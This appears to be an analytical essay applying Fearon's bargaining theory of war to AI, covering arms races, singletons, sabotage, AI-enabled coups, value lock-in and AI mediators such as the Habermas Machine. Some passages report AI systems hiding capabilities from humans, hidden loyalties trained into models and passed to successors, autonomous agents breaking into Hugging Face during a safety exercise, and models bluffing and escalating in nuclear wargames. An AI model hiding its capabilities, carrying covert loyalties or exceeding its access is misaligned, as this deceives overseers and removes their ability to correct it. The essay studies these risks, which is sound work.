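States are in a similar position when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. With the same costs as before, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.6, so any truce would tempt at least one of them to attack. AI could create this situation by making surprise cyberattacks on a rival's command systems more effective, or ease it by improving defences. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely cause a war alone, and more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems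 harder to solve.

AI monitoring would help enforce some promises. A system that analysed satellite images and factory records might detect a secret mobilisation early enough for the other side to respond, and the first striker would lose the element of surprise. But detection prevents cheating only if the victim can still respond effectively, and a state that has become much stronger can break a promise openly.

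### Fast and slow shifts in power

Germany faced this problem in 1914. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans and threaten their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thought this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, though he did not think it caused the war by itself.

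He extended his model to cover such cases. A and B now divide a new prize in every period, and the winner of a war takes all the later ones. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. The discount factor δ is the weight the states give the next period relative to this one. B, the declining state, attacks now when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c_B(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of prizes is worth ten times today's prize. This version of the model measures costs in units of one period's prize, so if a war would again cost B 15 per cent of everything at stake, c_B is 1.5. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.015.

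Suppose A's chance of winning will jump from 0.4 to 0.7 in a single period. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.23, so B attacks. Fighting now is worth 4.5 to B. In peace, the most A can give B today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. From the next period on, A will be strong enough to demand 85 per cent of each prize, and the rest is worth only 1.35 to B today, for a total of 2.35. Both sides would prefer an equal split for ever, worth 5 to each, to war, but A would have reason to break that deal as soon as it grew stronger.

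If the same rise takes ten periods, at three percentage points each, B never attacks. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.4, or −0.013, at the first step and lower at every later step. A can keep the peace in the first period by leaving B about 72 per cent of the prize, and B's share then falls gradually. With these numbers, B starts a war when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than six points in one period.

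So a fast improvement in one country's military AI could cause a war that the same improvement, made slowly, would not. B attacks to avoid the worse peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it is sure that A would never invade. Better forecasting does not prevent this, because B attacks only if it foresees the shift. The arithmetic assumes that a lead in AI becomes a lead on the battlefield, which may take years or never happen. Nuclear weapons also make war far more destructive than it is in this example.

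A rising state can sometimes calm its rival by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. A country that was ahead in AI might share its models or chips, which are easier to hand over than territory, or accept a limit on their use that its rival could verify. But few governments would find it easy to explain to voters why they were giving away part of their lead to avoid being attacked for it.

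### War between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humans. He considers systems that have goals at odds with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He excludes vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a war with us and so would have no need to bargain.

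Goldstein expects three problems to be worse between humans and AI systems than between states. The two sides would struggle to agree on who would win a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would have no precedent. Power would shift quickly, perhaps in jumps, as AI systems improved. The two sides might also find no shared limits to observe. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own.

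His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, making AI systems more like people, and including them in democratic institutions, even as citizens. Caps follow most directly from Fearon's condition, because they slow the shift in power. Humans are the declining side in that condition, so they would be the side with a reason to strike first. If the AI systems understood this, they would have a reason to hide their capabilities, which would make measurement harder when it was most needed.

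The analysis depends on AI systems having lasting goals of their own and being able to act together. Goldstein argues that they could pool resources and make collective decisions without a human government's help, or rebel inside a state as an ethnic group might. If they remain tools that different people use against each other, the ordinary model of war between states applies.

### Commitment also makes threats credible

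Many deals fail because the parties can't trust each other's promises, so a technology that made promises binding seems clearly good. Two governments might, for example, let AI systems carry out a treaty, using code that both could inspect and neither could alter.

The same technology would make threats binding. In the original example, A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, so if it threatens to fight unless it gets 0.74, B can call the bluff and offer 0.6. But if A has visibly placed its forces under a program that will attack unless A gets 0.74, B gives in, because the remaining 0.26 is slightly more than the 0.25 it expects from a war. A gains at B's expense, without a war. But B could also install a program that fights unless B keeps 0.49. If both install their programs at the same time, their demands add up to more than the whole prize and they go to war, even though they agree about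 the odds and the costs.

Each side therefore wants to bind itself before the other does, and this haste makes them more likely to commit to incompatible demands. Jesse Clifton discusses how commitment can support both cooperation and threats in his research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. Commitment technology helps peace when the parties use it to bind themselves to a settlement they have already reached, but it is dangerous when they use it to commit to opening demands.

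### AI models in simulated crises

The theory describes what perfectly rational states would do. Researchers have also tested how existing language models act when put in charge of imaginary states. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several earlier models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced a move and then secretly chose their actual move, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made a move more violent than the player had chosen, and the opponent did not know it was an accident.

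At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models also bluffed much as Fearon's theory would predict. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at moderate stakes it went beyond its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

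Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times the accident rule had raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

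The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. The side that escalates further in a turn generally gains territory, and a player wins by gaining enough of it. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions don't count ruined cities. In Fearon's terms, the players had a prize to win and very low costs of war, which left almost no bargaining range. A model that made a concession moved further from winning and got nothing in return. The prompts also described one player as an ambitious, unpredictable leader and the other as a leader who worried about looking weak.

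The 95 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AI advisers would lead real governments to use nuclear weapons. Payne's study had no human players for comparison. By his account, Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive than national security experts. Developers have since released successors to all three models Payne tested.

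A small set of games can show only that a behaviour is possible. GPT-5.2 looked safe in one kind of scenario and dangerous in another, so a government that tested an AI adviser only in crises without deadlines could badly misjudge it. To learn whether AI systems would find the deals that Fearon's model implies exist, researchers would need games in which the players can divide the prize and suffer realistic losses from fighting. They could then hide the players' strength in some games, reveal it in others, and count how often fighting breaks out in each.

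## Peace imposed by whoever controls the strongest AI

Fearon's two gunslingers cannot trust each other because they have no sheriff. One way to use AI for peace would be to make a single power too strong to challenge, so that it could fill that role. Its rivals would only have to see that fighting was hopeless, even if they still disagreed with it and held different values.

The bargaining model shows how this would change the terms. In the original example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning the province, and B could hold out for a quarter of it. If AI raises A's chance to 0.98 and a war would still cost B 0.15, B expects a net loss from fighting, so A can dictate the terms and take the whole province without a war.

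### Hobbes's sovereign and Bostrom's singleton

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for such a power in *Leviathan* (1651), just after the English Civil War. He thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Where nobody keeps order, even a peaceful man has a reason to attack his neighbour, for fear of being attacked first. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to submit to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. People would stay as proud and greedy as before, but they would lose more than they gained by attacking a neighbour. He also held that a sovereign who had conquered his subjects had the same rights as one they had chosen.

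Hobbes saw that kings face each other much as individuals do without a government, but he did not propose a sovereign over the kings. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. The machine might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people would hardly notice it.

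A singleton could stop arms races and other contests that no participant can safely leave. But Bostrom warns that "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. John Locke made a similar complaint about absolute rulers in 1689, writing that people who submit to one for safety avoid polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions.

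### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead of its adversaries by building powerful AI quickly and denying them advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He called this an "entente" strategy and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. Amodei did not require the coalition to be a singleton, which nobody could challenge. He thought that even a temporary lead might be enough if democracies could turn it into a lasting advantage.

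Amodei restated the plan in a grimmer form in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He now lists five defences against AI-enabled autocracy, beginning with a refusal to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. Sharing the benefits is not among them. He writes that a coalition with "predominance" in AI could both defend itself against autocracies and contain them. He is more worried than before about his own side, and compares armed democracies to an immune system, which can turn on the body it protects. He would let them use AI for defence except in ways that made them more like their adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether.

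Amodei is in a hurry because each generation of AI can help build the next, so a leader might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country that had fallen behind, since AI might locate its submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He also objects to a balance of power, because several AI-armed blocs could leave each other alone while each permanently repressed its own people. He would therefore risk a struggle for the lead to avoid a peace among permanent dictatorships.

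A critic in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls this division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". The critic also points out that Amodei is offering his technology to an American military whose commander-in-chief had just invaded another country. This is a fair objection to any plan that relies on its leading member staying benign, but it leaves open how democracies should respond if China gets ahead.

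In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the strategy would harm American security, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He reasons that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so whoever won the race would probably lose control of the AI they had built. If he is right, it makes no difference how well the coalition behaves. He wants both powers to build only AI tools that they can control. Amodei accepts that loss of control is a real danger but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

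### Sabotage as deterrence

China's leaders can also read Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence. If AI might disarm a nuclear power, they cannot count on their missiles to protect them from a dominant coalition, so they have a reason to act before the coalition becomes dominant.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on how a state might respond to a rival approaching superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that the rival might control the system and dominate everyone, or fail to control it and endanger everyone, and that either prospect is bad enough to justify sabotage. In Fearon's terms, such sabotage would be a preventive attack by a declining state. The threatened state could begin with covert cyberattacks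 that spoil the rival's training runs, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper predicts that each major power will hold back from an all-out bid for dominance because it knows the others can do this. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to happen earlier, while the rival is still training its system. At that stage, a bid for dominance may look to outsiders much like work on a better chatbot, so a government could easily strike too soon or too late.

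Sabotage may also only delay its target. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A year's delay might be enough for a rival to catch up in AI, but the rival would have to attack again whenever it fell behind, and each time the victim would have to decide whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how states would escalate, which would make such exchanges less deadly.

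Their argument still gives strong reason to doubt that the coalition could win quietly. The closer it came to predominance, the more its rivals would gain by sabotaging it. It could avoid sabotage only by moving too fast for them to react or by protecting its data centres too well for them to reach, and rivals who expected either would want to strike sooner.

### What the United States and China have agreed

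The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version keeps "AI". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to his remarks in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

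The planned US-China incident channel could matter a great deal if states come to expect sabotage. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. If agents like these got into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might well mistake the accident for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. But he says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

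Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump, while in the city, said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

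None of this limits the race. Announcing the agreement in an interview, Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan, and the presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

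Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, suspects that September's modest results are about the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That is a problem for Amodei's plan, because a rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept the coalition's offer. If the rival lost that hope, it would have more reason to turn to sabotage.

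### Who would control the controllers

Hobbes knew that even an absolute sovereign depends on other people. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, one speaker supposes that an army could make people obey the laws, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

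AI could make such refusals irrelevant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts, and those models might pass the loyalty on when they help to build their successors. A few people might also keep the best systems to themselves, which would give them an advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design over everyone who might resist them.

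Amodei has much the same fear, which he describes as too few "fingers on the button", but his plan makes the problem harder to avoid. The coalition would need to guard its best models closely to keep its lead over China, while Davidson and his co-authors want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that no small group has a monopoly. They also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and those auditors would need access to the coalition's secrets. The pledge to keep a human involved in military decisions would offer little protection, because one obedient person could satisfy it.

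Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and armies still need many people to supply and repair their machines. The danger depends on how much of that work AI takes over and whether checks on its use are in place first. Still, this risk means that a coalition of democracies could win the race to build the strongest AI and stop being democratic soon afterwards.

### How AI could make the order last

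Most dictatorships eventually fall. Rulers die and their heirs quarrel, officials stop believing in the cause, subjects rebel or foreigners invade. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could deal with all of these threats. AI systems need not age, and they could fill every post in which a human might grow disloyal. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. The paper concludes that an institution run by AI could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer. This would be value lock-in, in which one set of values stays in force for a very long time and nobody can revise it.

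Their argument relies partly on the fact that computers can copy information exactly and repair it. Suppose a regime stores its goals in three places, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Every year, the system restores all the copies to whatever the majority contain. The goals would be lost only if at least two copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, at least six would have to fail together, which would happen about once in two billion years. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. The extra copies would be useless against a flaw that all of them shared or an attacker who could reach all of them.

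Keeping the words intact does not keep their meaning fixed either. The phrase "equal protection of the laws" has been in the US constitution since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that it allowed Louisiana to separate black and white railway passengers, and in 1954 that it forbade states from separating black and white schoolchildren. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the regime could keep its original AI system unchanged and ask it how to interpret the goals. But a ruling system also has to learn, and a successor that has learned a great deal may judge differently from the original. The regime could test the successor against the original, but only on cases that somebody thought to include.

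The argument is weakest at the first step, where somebody has to give an AI system lasting goals and know that it has adopted them. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. If the first step fails, values might still be locked in, but they would not be the ones the founders chose. Finnveden and his co-authors also claim only that lock-in is feasible, and a coalition of democracies might well prefer to leave its successors free to change course. An order that lasted a century rather than a million years could still be a disaster for the people who lived under it, since few of them would outlive it.

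### Containment that may become resolution

This kind of order would contain conflict without resolving it. Amodei himself uses the word "contain" for what his coalition would do to autocracies. China's leaders would still want Taiwan and resent their rivals' power, but they would have no hope of getting their way by force.

Containment sometimes gives people time to resolve a conflict. In 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and imposed terms that no German government had accepted. By 1952 West Germany was governing most of its own affairs and had joined France and four other countries in a common market for coal and steel. Its people came to have a large stake in the settlement and kept to it even when they could have abandoned it. Yugoslavia's communist government kept the peace for more than forty years, partly by jailing nationalists of every kind, but after the party broke up in 1990, wars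 between the country's peoples killed more than 100,000.

During the quiet decades, an observer could not easily have told which of these settlements would last. This became clear once people were free to break them. People would never be free to break a peace imposed by a singleton that nobody could challenge, so even its rulers could not find out whether their subjects had stopped wanting to fight or had only given up. A coalition that wanted to find out would have to share power with its former rivals, as the Allies did with West Germany, and accept some risk that they would use that power against it.

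## AI as a mediator between people who disagree

A mediator helps the parties look for terms they will accept, and they stay free to refuse them. An AI that did this well could settle some disputes without giving anyone power over anyone else or changing what people value. AI can already write statements that many people on opposing sides endorse, but ending a war takes far more than agreement on a statement.

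### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Each participant deals privately with the system and never talks to the others. A typical group had five people and spent about fifteen minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

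1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model takes in all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
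6. The system produces new drafts that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank them, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, under which a draft that would beat every other draft head to head always wins. Suppose two people in a group of five want to lower the voting age to 16 for all elections, and the other three prefer a trial in local elections. A draft proposing the trial would beat one proposing the full change by three to two. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because one model writes all the drafts. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to winning people's endorsement.

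### Results with British volunteers

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training, and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what the group thought.

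The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators, but the comparison left out the round of criticism. Its practical advantage is speed, since it did in seconds what took a person several minutes.

People's opinions also moved closer together. Participants said before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". If four people in a group agreed and one disagreed, the group scored 80 minus 20, or 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement did not rise.

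Groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so perhaps any mediator, human or AI, who worked this way would have had the same effect. The second survey came straight after the discussions, so it could not show whether anyone's new opinion lasted.

The machine's statements represented minority opinions fairly well. In divided groups, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. Using software that places texts on a scale from agreement to disagreement, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Members' own opinions, however, tended to shift towards the majority, which gained supporters in about 30 per cent of discussions, while the minority gained them in 20 to 26 per cent.

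Finally, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They all discussed the same nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions did not change on Brexit, the one question that had divided the country most bitterly.

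### Later trials

Newer models have produced mixed results in other settings. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. An AI model played the angry customer. Each dispute had GPT-5, a novice human or no one as its mediator. GPT-5 reduced negative emotion more than the novices did and proposed more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for deleting a bad review. The evidence that it led to better deals was only marginally significant.

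Hale and Gratch also let the mediators see how much each side cared about each issue. Rivals usually hide this, for the reasons Fearon gave, so a mediator in a serious dispute would have much less information.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. They were as satisfied without an AI facilitator as with one, and felt about equally heard either way. These groups had no quarrel to begin with, so a facilitator may have had little to improve.

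An AI mediator also needs people who are willing to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Mediation also takes time, because participants still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save people effort, but they would miss the exchange that led some of DeepMind's volunteers to reconsider.

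### Politer arguments about guns

AI can also help opponents who are talking directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3. Before certain messages went out, the assistant offered three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to a different view, and one was more polite. Users could send, edit or ignore the rewordings, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

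The users' partners rated their conversations about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. The partners also became more willing to respect their opponents' views and let them be heard, by about 2.5 points overall and about 6 points in conversations long enough for four suggestions. Opinions about gun laws changed no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers had hoped for this, because they wanted to improve the conversation without manipulating anyone. When they contacted the participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect on attitudes towards opponents.

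Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found similar results with American and British participants. They used a language model to vary the tone of political messages, the reasons given and the willingness to compromise. Together, these changes made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but political attitudes did not change.

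The assistant therefore changed the tone of the argument but left the conflict of value in place. That could still be useful, because people who respect their opponents may find it easier to accept losing a vote peacefully. But outside an experiment, nobody assigns people an opponent to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that conversations can look friendlier because people have sorted themselves into like-minded groups and those who felt unheard have left.

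### How bridging selects statements

With hundreds of participants, somebody has to decide which of their many statements count as common ground. Counting total approval favours the larger side. Bridging selection instead ranks statements by how well they do across opposed groups. In its simplest form, a statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

score(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G,

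where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s.

Suppose that 80 people from the east bank of the river and 20 from the west bank vote on three statements about the shrine.

| Statement | East bank | West bank | Total approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The east bank should run the shrine | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| The two banks should alternate holy days | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
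| Everyone should be able to pray in safety | 95% | 90% | 94% | 90% |

East-bank control ranks above alternating holy days by total approval. Bridging reverses that order, and would still do so if the east bank sent 800 people. But the statement about safety ranks first under both rules, although it does the least to settle who runs the shrine.

Another method, which the social media platform X uses for its Community Notes, does not require anyone to define the groups in advance. It predicts each vote by adding up four terms:

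predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s.

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, and i_p is how readily this person agrees. The numbers f_p and f_s place the person and the statement on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The term i_s captures the appeal of the statement that the other terms don't explain, so a high i_s marks a statement that people like regardless of their side.

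### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of these methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, the organisers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to hold separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They then brought all three groups together. Konya works for Remesh, whose platform hosted the dialogues.

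Participants wrote anonymous statements and voted on each other's. Both bridging methods picked promising statements, GPT-4 condensed these into a short list, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording. Participants then voted on the final list with no AI involved. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one. Every final statement won at least 84 per cent support in each of the three groups. The demand participants ranked first, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, won at least 92 per cent in each. The statement with the least support called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion.

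AI condensed the statements in a few hours, while negotiators can take months over texts this sensitive. Machine translation let people take part in Hebrew, Arabic or English. But people solved one of the hardest problems themselves. Israeli participants had said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers worried that this would also forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. They agreed that nobody should call the attack morally right, but that anyone could try to explain its causes.

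All the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered. The Israeli government, its army and Hamas were not represented, nor was the general public on either side. Konya and colleagues say that the results do not show what most Israelis or Palestinians think. They also published only some of the results and had no comparison group. High agreement among people who already work for peace is not very surprising, although many of them had doubted that a joint dialogue was possible so soon after the attack.

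### How the United Nations uses AI dialogues

The United Nations has used Remesh for peace work since 2020 and, by Konya and colleagues' count, has run more than 60 dialogues on it, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. In Libya, the UN envoy Stephanie Williams ran dialogues during ceasefire negotiations. Participants vote on a sample of each other's statements, and software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. The UN's mediators still do the negotiating, but they learn from the results what a large number of people want, including many who would never get a seat at peace talks.

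The Finnish conflict mediation organisation CMI, the UN's political department and the Peace Research Institute Oslo have published joint guidance on such work (CMI, 2026). The guidance recommends involving people at every stage of a peace process and describes access to the technology as only a first step.

Negotiators can also use AI to help their own side. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* reports that Dmitriev, a Russian envoy, said AI can draft a diplomatic agreement and then suggest how to make it better reflect Russia's position. He did not say whether he had done this in the talks on Ukraine.

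An AI mediator meant to be neutral may still treat the two sides differently. *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* reports that when Steinert and Kazenwadel asked ChatGPT about deaths from Israeli airstrikes in Gaza, its estimates were on average 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. They tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but anyone proposing an AI mediator should run the same check on a current model.

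### What agreed wording can hide

In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". Arab governments took this to mean all the territories. Israel took it to mean some of them, pointing out that the English text did not say "the territories". Both sides could accept the resolution because they read it differently, and they argued over its meaning for decades.

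Konya and colleagues warn that bridging favours bland statements, since these are the easiest for everyone to accept. An AI trained to maximise endorsement might learn to write them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a group statement because it fairly describes their disagreement, even if they don't share all of its views. Such a statement can be a useful basis for further talks, but it is not a decision.

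Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague wording attracts wider support. They measured vagueness by asking people whether a rule permits particular actions. If a share x says yes, that case scores 4x(1 − x) for disagreement, and the rule's score is the average over many cases. For example, "everyone should be able to pray in safety" may or may not permit guards to search worshippers. That case scores 1, the maximum, if people split evenly, and 0.36 if nine in ten give the same answer.

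When Dong and colleagues applied this measure to two large public discussions, vaguer statements did not win broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This suggests that an AI mediator need not be vague to produce popular statements. The results are preliminary, and language models judged the cases in place of people. A statement can also be clear but bland. "Killing children is wrong" hides very little disagreement, but it does not help anyone decide where to draw a border.

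### Who chooses the voting rule

Suppose five people rate two drafts from 1 to 7. Four give the first draft 7 and the fifth gives it 1. All five give the second draft 5. The first draft wins if the system compares average ratings, 5.8 against 5. The second wins if the system follows the philosopher John Rawls in putting the worst-off person first, because its lowest rating is 5 instead of 1. In a ranked vote, the first draft wins by four to one, unless the designer counts the fifth person's vote more than four times as heavily as each of the others.

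In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) present the choice of rule as an advantage, because anyone can inspect the rule and a designer could deliberately strengthen minority voices. They are right that an open rule is better than a human mediator's unstated preferences. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and groups that disagree about how much a minority should count will also disagree about that choice.

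Bridging can also leave people out. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example with two groups of six. Most people like a statement that nobody in the other group accepts, so those statements score zero. One person in each group likes the same three other statements, which each score one-sixth and win all three places. Ten of the twelve people therefore support none of the statements chosen as common ground.

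Some critics object to aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought discussion should be organised to produce consensus. A system that rewards agreement may give people too little opportunity to find out what they really disagree about.

### Mediating between people who are fighting

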